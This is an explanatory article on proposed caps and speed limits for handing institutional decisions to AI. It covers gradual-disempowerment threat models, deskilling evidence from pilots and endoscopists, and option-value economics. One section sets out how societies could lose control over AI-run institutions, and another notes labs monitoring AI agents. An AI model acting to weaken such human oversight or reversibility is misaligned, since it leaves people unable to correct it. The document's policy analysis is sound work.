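# Delegation caps and adoption speed limits to preserve human oversight of AI

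## What the proposals are and what they aim to protect

Proposed delegation caps would restrict how much decision-making an institution may hand to artificial intelligence (AI), and adoption speed limits would restrict how quickly it may do so. Both are meant to keep people able to check the AI's work and, if necessary, resume doing it themselves.

An imaginary benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year and employs 100 caseworkers to decide them. It buys an AI system that decides 95% of claims on its own and passes the difficult 5% to staff with a draft decision attached. Claimants who used to wait weeks get an answer in minutes, and the office stops recruiting. Five years later, the experienced caseworkers have retired or moved to other jobs, and the few people left have only ever edited drafts. Then a court finds that the system has been applying the wrong rule on part-time earnings,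 and orders the office to decide 30,000 old claims again by hand. The office has the legal power to do this, but nobody on its staff can decide a claim unaided.

### The terms

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision or perform a function that a person otherwise would. The office has delegated at least 95% of its claims, and arguably more, because the drafts influence how staff handle the rest.

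In the process, the office lost oversight capacity, which is the skill, information, time and authority people need to check an AI system's decisions and change them. An office can lose some of these and keep others. This one still has the authority and the case files, but it no longer has the skill or the staff hours. It has also lost reversibility, which is the ability to return a function to people within a stated time and at a tolerable cost. The stated time matters because almost any office could rebuild a trained workforce if a court gave it ten years.

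A delegation cap is a ceiling on the amount or share of decisions or functions that an institution hands to AI. A rate limit restricts how fast that amount or share may grow but sets no final level. A staffing floor requires a minimum number of qualified people, regardless of what the AI can do. To see how their effects differ at the benefits office, suppose a caseworker decides 1,000 claims a year, the office starts with no automation, and it keeps no more staff than the rule or the remaining claims require.

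| Rule | Caseworkers after 5 years | Caseworkers after 10 years | Time for the year-10 staff to redo 30,000 claims, doing nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 5 | 6 years |
| Delegation cap of 60% | 40 | 40 | 9 months |
| Rate limit of 10 percentage points a year | 50 | 5 | 6 years |
| Staffing floor of 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 months |

The numbers in every row are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the remaining staff still know how to decide a claim. The rate limit gives the office several years to notice problems, but if nobody uses that time, the office ends up where it would have been with no rule. The cap keeps the most staff but also causes the most delay, because 35,000 claimants a year wait for a caseworker when a machine could have answered them the same day.

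### The gradual disempowerment argument

A single hollowed-out office is a management failure that its managers could fix, but the case for limits across a whole society rests on a broader argument about humanity's future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that governments, economies and cultures mostly produce things people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. For example, a state funded by taxes on its citizens has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and that reason is weaker if the state is funded by taxes on AI profits instead.

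Each decision to hand work to AI makes sense to whoever makes it. A firm that keeps people in jobs a machine does better loses ground to a firm that doesn't, and ministries and armies face the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues add that investment in human skills suffers too. In the benefits office, training a caseworker for work the AI already does looks like waste in each year's budget. Social systems such as the economy and the state also affect one another. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. As these systems depend less on people, people have less leverage to reverse the trend, and the paper's end point is a population that can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. This can happen even if every AI system is obedient and none schemes or seizes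 power.

The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this claim, and the evidence from them is mixed. Several Gulf monarchies raise little tax from their citizens' work and give them little say in government, which fits the argument. Norway also has oil and is a thriving democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. That suggests strong institutions can outlast the dependence that helped build them, at least while most of the economy around them still runs on human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI progress had not stalled by the end of 2026, but if it did while AI was still poor at handling contested claims or delicate negotiations, institutions would still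 need people for those tasks and the argument would be much weaker.

The proposals protect two different things, which their advocates don't always separate. These are an institution's ability to check its AI and take a function back from it, and society's general dependence on human participation. Keeping twenty well-trained caseworkers in an office that once had a hundred might do a great deal to preserve the institution's ability, but it does almost nothing to preserve society's dependence on people. That would need something closer to a broad cap, which would cost far more.

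On remedies, the paper is much less specific than its diagnosis. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three ways to limit AI influence:

- regulation that requires human oversight of critical decisions, limits AI autonomy in particular domains, and restricts AI ownership of assets or participation in markets;
- progressive taxes on revenue from AI, with the proceeds going to people;
- cultural norms that favour human agency and oppose AI that is too autonomous or too hard to hold to account.

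This list sets no percentage limit, no permitted rate of growth and no test of whether an institution could reverse the delegation. The authors expect such measures to serve mostly as "stopgaps", and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. This follows from their own reasoning, because if competition drives delegation, it will also reward whoever gets around the rule. Their separate list of ways to strengthen human influence includes a proposal for more delegation, in which AI representatives would argue for people's interests at a speed people can't match.

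### Participation thresholds

The closest thing to a specification comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who can settle an outcome if they agree. In this model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways: fewer people may hold decision-making roles, AI systems may gain decision-making power of their own, or AI systems may determine which options reach the people who decide. All three have happened at the benefits office, the third through its draft decisions.

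Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains, such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The right minimum would depend on how much human participation each domain needs for decisions to be legitimate and reversible. This is stricter than a staffing floor. An office that employed twenty qualified caseworkers but made every decision without them could meet the floor, but it would fail a participation threshold because its decisions would not depend on whether the caseworkers agreed.

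They also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which means maintaining the expertise, institutional knowledge and deliberative arrangements it would require. This is probably the easiest recommendation to act on. The benefits office could switch its system off for a week each year and count the claims its staff decide correctly. The remaining recommendations are for new evaluations of how AI changes who decides and for long-run tracking of the human share in decisive coalitions, for which the report supplies three metrics. The tracking needs to run for years because no single change looks catastrophic.

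Within the model's mathematics, agency erosion has a definite end state, in which one minimal coalition decides everything. A formal model can't show whether any real government is moving towards that state, or how fast, because that requires empirical evidence.

### How much of this is law

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that caps the share of decisions an institution may delegate to AI, or how fast that share may grow. Participation thresholds and reversibility tests are recommendations from researchers.

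The general rules closest to a delegation cap apply to individual decisions. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a state benefits office with that authorisation could automate 95% of its claims, or all of them. The EU's AI Act goes a little further. It treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and will require their users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That duty does not apply yet, and it covers the quality of oversight without limiting how many decisions can be delegated.

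Binding limits on automation, outsourcing and fleet growth exist in some industries, including aviation, nuclear power and robotaxis. Regulators wrote them mostly to protect safety or continuity of service, and none was designed to stop a society from gradually becoming dependent on AI. They are still the best evidence of how such limits work in practice.

### The case that adoption already has speed limits

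Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the pace of adoption will largely regulate itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan separates invention (a new method, such as large language models), innovation (a product built on it, such as an AI code editor) and diffusion (people and organisations taking the product up). Diffusion starts with early adoption and continues with adaptation, when users rearrange what they do around the new tool. Each step takes time. There is a big gap between models and products, and a model's test scores are a poor guide to whether a product is useful. An office that wants to automate claims processing has to buy the system, connect it to old records, satisfy auditors and lawyers, and retrain its staff. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first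 had to redesign their factories.

The view of AI as normal technology leaves room for limits on delegation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives institutions and policymakers many points at which to intervene. They hold this view even for AI that improves itself, and they think many of the limits on AI's power should lie outside the AI systems, as a delegation cap does. The disagreement is over whether ordinary friction in adoption already gives institutions enough time to learn. If it does, a further limit mostly delays the benefits.

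There are two reasons to doubt that friction is enough. First, it slows delegation but doesn't limit how much is eventually delegated, so a benefits office that takes fifteen years to reach 95% delegation may still end up with no competent caseworkers. Second, the procurement rules, old databases and settled habits that make an organisation slow to adopt a system will make it just as slow to stop using that system once it has rebuilt its routines around it.

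*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the reasoning on different grounds. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author also opposes slowing down defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up offensive ones, so someone can reject the natural-speed-limits view and still oppose artificial limits.

Adoption since then has been quick in some places, but it has taken very different forms. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its launch in November 2022. Most of that is early adoption in Narayanan's sense, in which individuals ask for help and no institution gives up a function. The AI companies themselves have gone much further. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate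 more of the process of building their successors. The company now publishes measures of how much of its AI research and development AI performs and how well people oversee the agents that do it, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from within. AI companies face few of the usual delays, because they build the tool they are adopting, their staff already know how to use it, and they need no lengthy procurement. Their experience is a poor guide to how fast a benefits office will change, but it shows that natural speed limits can be weak where the stakes are high.

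### Limiting capability is a separate matter

Some of the same companies now propose limits on how capable AI may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on the capability of superintelligence relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they do not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses gains from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against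 a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models with roughly equal perplexity but capability ratings of 127 and 149. Unlike these limits on what companies build, a delegation limit governs how institutions use whatever AI exists. Even a system far short of superintelligence could leave the benefits office without a competent caseworker.

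## Whether people lose the ability to take a task back

A limit on delegation is worth imposing only if delegation erodes something that takes a long time to rebuild. If former caseworkers could relearn their job in two weeks, the benefits office could automate every claim tomorrow and retrain people when the court order arrived.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people who supervise a machine tend to lose the skills they would need to do its job. The paper is mainly about industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

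Taking a task back from automation depends on practice that the automation has removed. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge that people build by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing lately. Manual operators used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time. Because a takeover usually means something has already gone wrong, an operator who is out of practice has to do work that demands more skill than ordinary running.

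Operators get less practice as automation improves, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training. The loss of skill can also take years to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant are former manual operators, who still have skills that their successors won't. At the benefits office, the early reviewers of the AI's drafts had decided thousands of claims themselves.

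Even careful managers may let their staff's checking skills decay. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that checks work with both people and an automated checker, and chooses how much to spend on keeping its people in practice. With the weakest checker in the simulation, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest, it catches 99.3% and then 21.5%, because it has stopped paying for routine practice. The managers in the model foresee this and bear the full cost of every missed error, but letting the skill go is still cheaper. They start rebuilding it as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods the gap between the two organisations has narrowed to 6 percentage points. Gan and Gan chose the model's parameters, so the results show that the decay can be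 rational but not how large it is in any real workplace.

### Four kinds of loss

An institution can lose the ability to take a task back in four ways. Its experienced people can get worse at the task. Newcomers may never learn it. The institution can lose knowledge, such as the reason for a rule on part-time earnings or which old records are unreliable. And its staff can lose the authority to overrule the AI, either formally or in practice, because nobody acts on their objections.

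These losses need different remedies. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of a skill people once had as the most straightforward harm to fix, at least in principle, because they can start practicing again. It is also the easiest to notice, since people who used to pass a test start doing worse, whereas someone who never learned the skill has no earlier score to compare with. Most of the research on professionals concerns skills they already had.

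### Which skills airline pilots kept

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. Only two said they ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director (which displays the control movements to make) switched off, but the group could still do it reasonably well. Arriving at an unfamiliar airport this way, the pilots missed one of 48 course assignments, seven of 48 speeds and five of 48 altitudes, compared with zero, four and one with full automation.

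Navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three went below the minimum permitted altitude, and seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land must give up and climb. Yet 15 could still tune the old radio beacons and fly to one. They had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

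The pilots also struggled with instrument faults. When the researchers made one altimeter read incorrectly and disabled the automatic warning, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which suggests that attentive supervision might preserve some skill, but this is only a correlation. Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they inferred that skills had faded from the pilots' training and from older studies of forgetting.

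Manual skills also fade over time. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a manual instrument approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

### Doctors who worked with AI

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors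 found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms. The patients differed between the two periods, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and 19 doctors is a small group. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most, barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Budzyń and colleagues also acknowledge that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients. The centres' caseload in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The study had no comparison centre without AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter. In a reply printed alongside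 a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), three members of the original team described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

Two of the study's own numbers make me-too conclusions about forgotten skill hard to sustain.

In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the earlier period. Either they got worse both with and without AI, or something else changed during those months. They were also still doing 47% of their examinations without AI. A drop within three months despite that much practice looks more like reduced attention than lost ability, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. If so, a delegation cap of 50% would not have prevented the drop.

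In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
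| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. A modest loss is still possible, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that group was gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were alternating between AI and unaided work, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped using AI, so the Polish effect may be real but temporary.

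Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline either. For three years they tracked one centre with AI in half its examination rooms, and they analysed 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in the rooms without AI.

These studies give little reason to think that AI assistance causes lasting harm to experienced endoscopists' skills. They are weaker evidence about delegation, because the doctors still performed every examination and the AI only flagged possible abnormalities. Staff in an office where AI decides 95% of claims would lose far more practice than these doctors did.

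### Newcomers who never learn the task

Randomised experiments on learners are less reassuring. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 online participants in total. In the first, people solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot in a sidebar. The researchers removed the chatbot without warning for the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57% of those problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

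Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who did badly on the practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that screen. A second experiment screened people with an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so that difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, so the people who did worse had probably missed the practice and got used to quick answers.

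*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who asked for AI help did worse once they no longer had it. They also asked for more help when it cost them less.

Studies in schools cover longer periods. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students given an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher in practice, but 17% lower than other students in a later exam without it. A version that guided students through problems raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 30-month study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which estimated that AI adoption raised homework scores but lowered closed-book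 exam scores.

The evidence on working professionals is thinner. *Brainrot* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice software engineers had to learn a programming library. According to Gan and Gan, the results varied with how people used the AI. In a field study that Tsipursky mentions, however, inexperienced employees seemed to keep what they had learned with AI's help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who hand a task to AI agents may never build the foundations of expertise in it, but it is a position paper and doesn't test this claim.

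A tool that makes trainees work through a case may therefore do less harm than one that gives them the answer, even if both handle the same share of cases. But no teaching method helps an office that has decided to stop hiring trainees, as the benefits office did.

### Institutional knowledge and authority

The literature on institutional knowledge and authority offers mostly arguments and small examples. Gan and Gan give one from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by 59.8% and its pool of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so the number of submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. A count of everyone involved in checking would not have shown this shortage. Likewise, an office with fifty people who can decide simple claims still has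 a shortage if it loses the two who know how to resolve a conflict between rules.

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines a public agency that sends an applicant a clear and correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule was framed that way. Yao's argument is philosophical, but it identifies a plausible way for people to gradually lose the ability to take a task back. Each successful delegation removes an occasion for judgment, and the institution then redesigns its work on the assumption that it will rarely need judgment.

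Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Those operators knew they could run the plant themselves. A caseworker who has never decided a claim unaided may have the same formal power to overrule the machine, but has little basis for using it. Yao adds that a right to refuse means little if refusing brings delay or worse service.

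### How fast skill fades and how long it takes to return

Anyone setting a rate limit needs both numbers, but neither is available for most office work. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and recognizing abnormal situations. Gan and Gan cite a broader review that also found that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones.

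Some regulators set minimum amounts of recent practice. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Regulators consider these minimums prudent for people who recently had the skill, but the rules don't establish how long a beginner would need. In colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research that put the threshold for adequate detection at 325 examinations of male patients and 539 of female patients.

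Refresher training doesn't always work. In the simulator study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the faults no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But that evidence is about learning a skill, and there is little direct evidence that refresher training restores a skill lost to automation.

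Gan and Gan show why an institution needs people who are already competent, not just a promise to retrain. If a fraction *q* of ability survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to help, an institution that needs ability *K* throughout that time must start with *K*/*q*^(*L*−1). Suppose the benefits office needs the equivalent of 20 competent caseworkers during an outage, and new trainees take four quarters to become useful. The office must start with the equivalent of 24 caseworkers if it loses 5% of its ability each quarter, 28 if it loses 10%, and 40 if it loses 20%. It needs fewer if deciding claims by hand restores lost skill, or if trainees are already partway through training.

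Small tests won't be enough for the office to measure its own rate of loss. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones can distinguish a weak reserve from a strong one but can't detect decay over a single period. Detecting that decay takes more cases, longer intervals or results pooled across staff.

### The objection that old skills are obsolete

Some of the skills people lose by delegating aren't worth keeping. Yao notes that most people no longer grind grain, navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables. Van de Sande and colleagues call the change in colonoscopy "skill reallocation", and suggest that a doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame might spend more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. A rule that made caseworkers add up part-time earnings by hand would preserve a routine skill but leave claimants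 worse off.

According to Gan and Gan, an institution needs no human reserve when a second automated checker is good enough or when the decision can safely wait. Bainbridge similarly recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping a process is simple and cheap. Benefit payments can't wait long, so the office can't rely on pausing them.

Defenders of limits can reply that people need to keep only the skills to judge the AI's decisions and take the work back. In Yao's example, a doctor should notice when a risk score is clinically implausible but need not calculate every score by hand. Gan and Gan agree that an institution can preserve its ability to check the AI's work without preserving every task that taught people how, and that simulations or designed exercises may be enough. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off and auditing performance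 separately with and without it.

This narrows what a limit has to protect, but protecting it still takes work. Judging takes far fewer people than taking the task back, since a handful of experts could audit the benefits system, while redoing 30,000 claims takes 30 person-years. But judgment is the part that fades. The pilots could still tune a radio beacon, an obsolete routine, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were. Bainbridge doubted that people retain such knowledge from a classroom without practical exercises, and pointed out that unforeseen faults can't be simulated. The office can let software do the arithmetic, but its caseworkers probably still have to decide some claims from scratch, including ordinary ones, to learn to recognize the strange ones.

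## Whether keeping the option to reverse is worth the cost

Keeping caseworkers' skills up to date costs the benefits office money every year, and claimants whose cases are reserved for them wait longer. In return, the office can still reverse its decision to use the AI. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. They have had a way to calculate it since 1974, when they were considering decisions about land and forests.

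### Where option value comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a planner deciding whether to permanently develop a natural area. The future benefits of development are uncertain, but the planner will know more about them later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, planners who treat the average expected outcome as certain take the permanent step too often, even if they don't mind risk.

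Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof. In the first period the planner either develops the land (1) or preserves it (0), and receives a benefit B₁. The second-period benefit, B₂, also depends on θ, a fact the planner learns just before that period starts. E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. Developing now is worth

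B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

because development is permanent and leaves nothing to decide later. A planner who preserves the land can choose again after learning θ, so preserving it is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

A plain expected-value sum ignores that second choice and fixes the later action in advance:

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The difference between the last two lines is the option value. It can't be negative, because choosing the better action in each case does at least as well on average as choosing one action for every case.

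According to the OECD, option value arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Arrow and Fisher did not conclude that permanent steps are wrong. Replying to a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out that the lost option is a cost to weigh against the benefits, and that developing at once can still be the best choice.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later made the same reasoning standard in the theory of business investment. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises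 is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the year's lost revenue would outweigh the benefit of waiting. Fisher shows that the environmental and business versions are algebraically equivalent.

The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed, whereas a delegation cap is a partial step. Some later theorists found cases where a planner who expects to learn more should commit more at first. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the genuine exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. Fisher was defending his own theorem, and the dispute is a reason to calculate whether a cap is worthwhile for each function before imposing it.

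### A worked example

Suppose full automation gains the benefits office 10 units a period, but there is a 30% chance that the AI proves harmful in the second period, perhaps because it has been misapplying a rule and testing missed the error. The harm would be 40 units, and by then nobody could take the work back from the AI.

The office could instead cap automation at 60% for the first period. It would gain 6 and spend 2 on keeping its caseworkers' expertise. In the second period it could either automate everything or return the work to people, depending on what it had learned.

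| First-period choice | First period | Second period if the AI is sound (70%) | Second period if it is harmful (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 10 | 10 | −40 | 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 |
| 60% cap | 6 − 2 | 10 | 0 | 6 − 2 + 7 = 11 |

A manager who fixed the plan for both periods at the start would reject the cap. Full automation in the second period loses 5 units on average, so the best fixed plan under the cap is to take the work back after the first period. That plan yields only the 4 units from the first period, compared with 5 from automating everything immediately. This comparison leaves out an option value of 7 units.

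The table assumes that the office always detects harm in time. If it does so only with probability *q*, it will sometimes go on to automate everything and lose 40 anyway, and the cap is worth 11 − 12(1 − *q*). This exceeds 5 only when *q* is above 0.5. (If *q* is below about 0.42, an absence of bad news is such weak evidence that the office should take the work back regardless. That is worth 4, so the cap still loses.)

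Another way to see this is that the cap costs 6, of which 4 is forgone gains and 2 is upkeep, and avoids an expected loss of 12*q*. More generally, a temporary cap pays when

*q* × probability of harm × size of harm > forgone gains + upkeep.

If the chance of harm were 10%, the expected loss would be 4, and the cap would not be worthwhile even with perfect detection. The break-even chance is 15%. An advocate of a cap therefore has to argue that serious harm is reasonably likely or would be very large, and that the office would probably catch it.

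### Gradual adoption across an economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. Sectors that have switched would then try to switch back, but each might be unable to. A disaster does more damage if the technology is more capable.

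A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, and *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors should adopt as time passes, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is typically slow at first and then accelerates.

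In their illustration, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It costs affected sectors between one and five times their output, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one will ever happen falls to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

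A technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly if it could cause a sufficiently damaging disaster. Faster growth makes a later disaster more damaging, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. But where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up optimal adoption.

The chance of being stuck, *η*, matters most for delegation. If *η* were zero, the right-hand side of the rule would also be zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better. An institution that pays to keep its work reversible can therefore justify adopting faster. On this reasoning, money spent on the caseworkers' skills is partly an investment in using more AI.

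Institutions might not choose this protection themselves. In the model, firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, suppose claimants bear half of the damage of 40 and the office ignores their share. The office then values full automation at 10 + 7 − 6 = 11, the same as the cap, although its true value is still 5. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax tailored to each sector could correct the incentives. A regulator without enough information to set such taxes could still do better than leaving firms alone by keeping the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology until a later date.

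All of this depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however much they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose it for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early use might teach people about the risks or increase them. They also assume that society is risk-neutral. Their figure of 40 to 60 years illustrates how the model works, and nobody should base a timetable on it.

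### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. A planner chooses how much to automate in each of two periods. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share automated, so a planner who automates nothing learns nothing. Gans compares this with "lab learning", where the chance of discovery is the same however much is automated.

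The table applies Gans's payoffs to a benefit of 10 and damage of 50 at full automation, which is a net loss of 40 as in the worked example. Here, though, a harmful AI does damage in both periods. There is no discounting, and lab tests catch a harmful system half the time. "Permanent" means that the planner can't later reduce the share automated in the first period. Each figure is the best share to automate in that period. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft for the best permanent share contains a slip, so these figures come from maximising the draft's payoff equations directly.)

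| Chance that the AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, permanent | Lab reveals harm, reversible | Lab reveals harm, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 0% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, which is closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, the planner should wait. Their case for delay weakens if use reveals the harm, and becomes a case for adopting sooner if the planner can also pull back. At a 30% chance of harm, automating everything loses an expected 5 in the first period, but the planner then knows whether to continue, which is worth 7.

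When adoption is permanent, being able to learn through use favours partial adoption. A planner who would otherwise automate everything holds some back, and one who would otherwise automate nothing may automate a little. At a 30% chance of harm, however, even a trial is too risky. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* similarly finds that the usual case for waiting can disappear when only a permanent commitment produces information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

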